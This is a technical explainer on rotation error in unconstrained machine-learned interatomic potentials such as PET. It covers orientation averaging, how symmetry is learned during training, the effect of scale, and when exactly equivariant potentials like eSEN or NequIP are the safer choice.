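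Averaging a potential's predictions over orientations makes it more nearly equivariant but not necessarily much more accurate, because it removes only the part of the mean squared error that comes from the spread between orientations. Removing a rotation error that is 10% of the root-mean-square error lowers the root-mean-square error by 0.5%, and removing one that is 31% lowers it by 5%.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that averaging the plain network's predictions over rotations lowered its loss by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged, and adding more rotations soon stopped helping. Most of the gap between the plain network and eSEN must therefore come from something other than rotation error in the final output.

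### Rotation error in a general-purpose potential

In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) trained PET on a dataset of very diverse molecules and materials. They rotated each structure through a grid of orientations, turned the predictions back, and used their standard deviation as the rotation error. The median ratio of rotation error to absolute error was 10% for energy, 31% for directly predicted forces, and 26% for directly predicted stress, a 3×3 matrix that describes the internal forces in a material.

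PET probably does best on energy partly because its starting weights made its outputs almost independent of orientation before training. When training began, the predicted forces behaved like numbers that rotation leaves unchanged. They began to behave like vectors only after about 20 passes.

Domina and colleagues also reduced the rotation error without retraining the whole network. They refitted the last linear layer to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty on the variance between orientations, a problem with an exact solution. The rotation error fell modestly for energy and forces and by half for part of the stress, while the prediction error rose by less than 1%.

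#### Targets that PET struggles to learn

A low rotation error can also mean that the network has learned nothing. Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict the part of a molecule's electron density that varies with direction in a complicated way (angular order 8, where a vector has order 1). The prediction error did not improve over 2,000 passes. PET's predictions shrank towards zero, and its rotation error fell with them.

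PET learned the target when given more detailed angular information about each pair of atoms. It succeeded with angular functions up to order 4 or 8 as inputs, but still failed with functions up to order 2. The added angular information gives an unconstrained network some of the geometric features that seem to help eSEN, without building in equivariance.

PET was also slow to start learning a quantity that stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection. It made no progress for about 120 training passes and then learned quickly. Computing this quantity requires combining at least three vectors, and the untrained network had almost no features of that kind.

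### Size and rotation error

None of these measurements shows how rotation error depends on the size of PET. Langer and colleagues mention a larger version, with six message-passing layers instead of four and a slightly longer range. Its total force error was lower (14.4 against 17.1 meV/Å), but they measured rotation error only in the smaller version. Shen and colleagues found that rotation error fell quickly during training in other molecular models, whatever their size, but Gruver and colleagues found that larger image classifiers had lower equivariance error.

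The test-time averaging in the scaling study gives indirect evidence of how rotation error changes with scale. If averaging lowers the loss by the same factor at every compute budget, the error it removes must shrink about as fast as the rest. Unconstrained potentials trained with more compute would then have less rotation error in absolute terms, but it would remain about the same share of the total. This does not isolate the effect of model size, because the runs with larger compute budgets also used more training data.

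It would be fairly easy to test directly how model size affects rotation error. *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning* (2026) describes PET models in three sizes trained on the same data, and *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) provides PET models as free downloads. One could run each size on rotated copies of the same structures and report the rotation error both in meV and as a fraction of the total error.

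### Choosing a potential

A learned symmetry can be good enough for simulating liquids and solids similar to the training data. On water, PET had average errors of 74 meV for energy and 17 meV/Å for forces, compared with published errors of 120 meV and 21 meV/Å for NequIP, an exactly equivariant potential. The comparison is only approximate because the data were split differently for the two models, but it gives no sign that PET is less accurate for lacking built-in symmetry.

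Built-in symmetry is safer for isolated molecules, especially in gas-phase reactions, where angular momentum can affect the result. It is also better when a simulation may reach structures unlike those in the training set. Langer and colleagues warn that testing cannot rule out rare structures for which an unconstrained potential gives grossly unphysical predictions. They suggest occasionally computing the rotational average during a simulation and comparing it with the raw prediction, since a growing difference is a warning sign.
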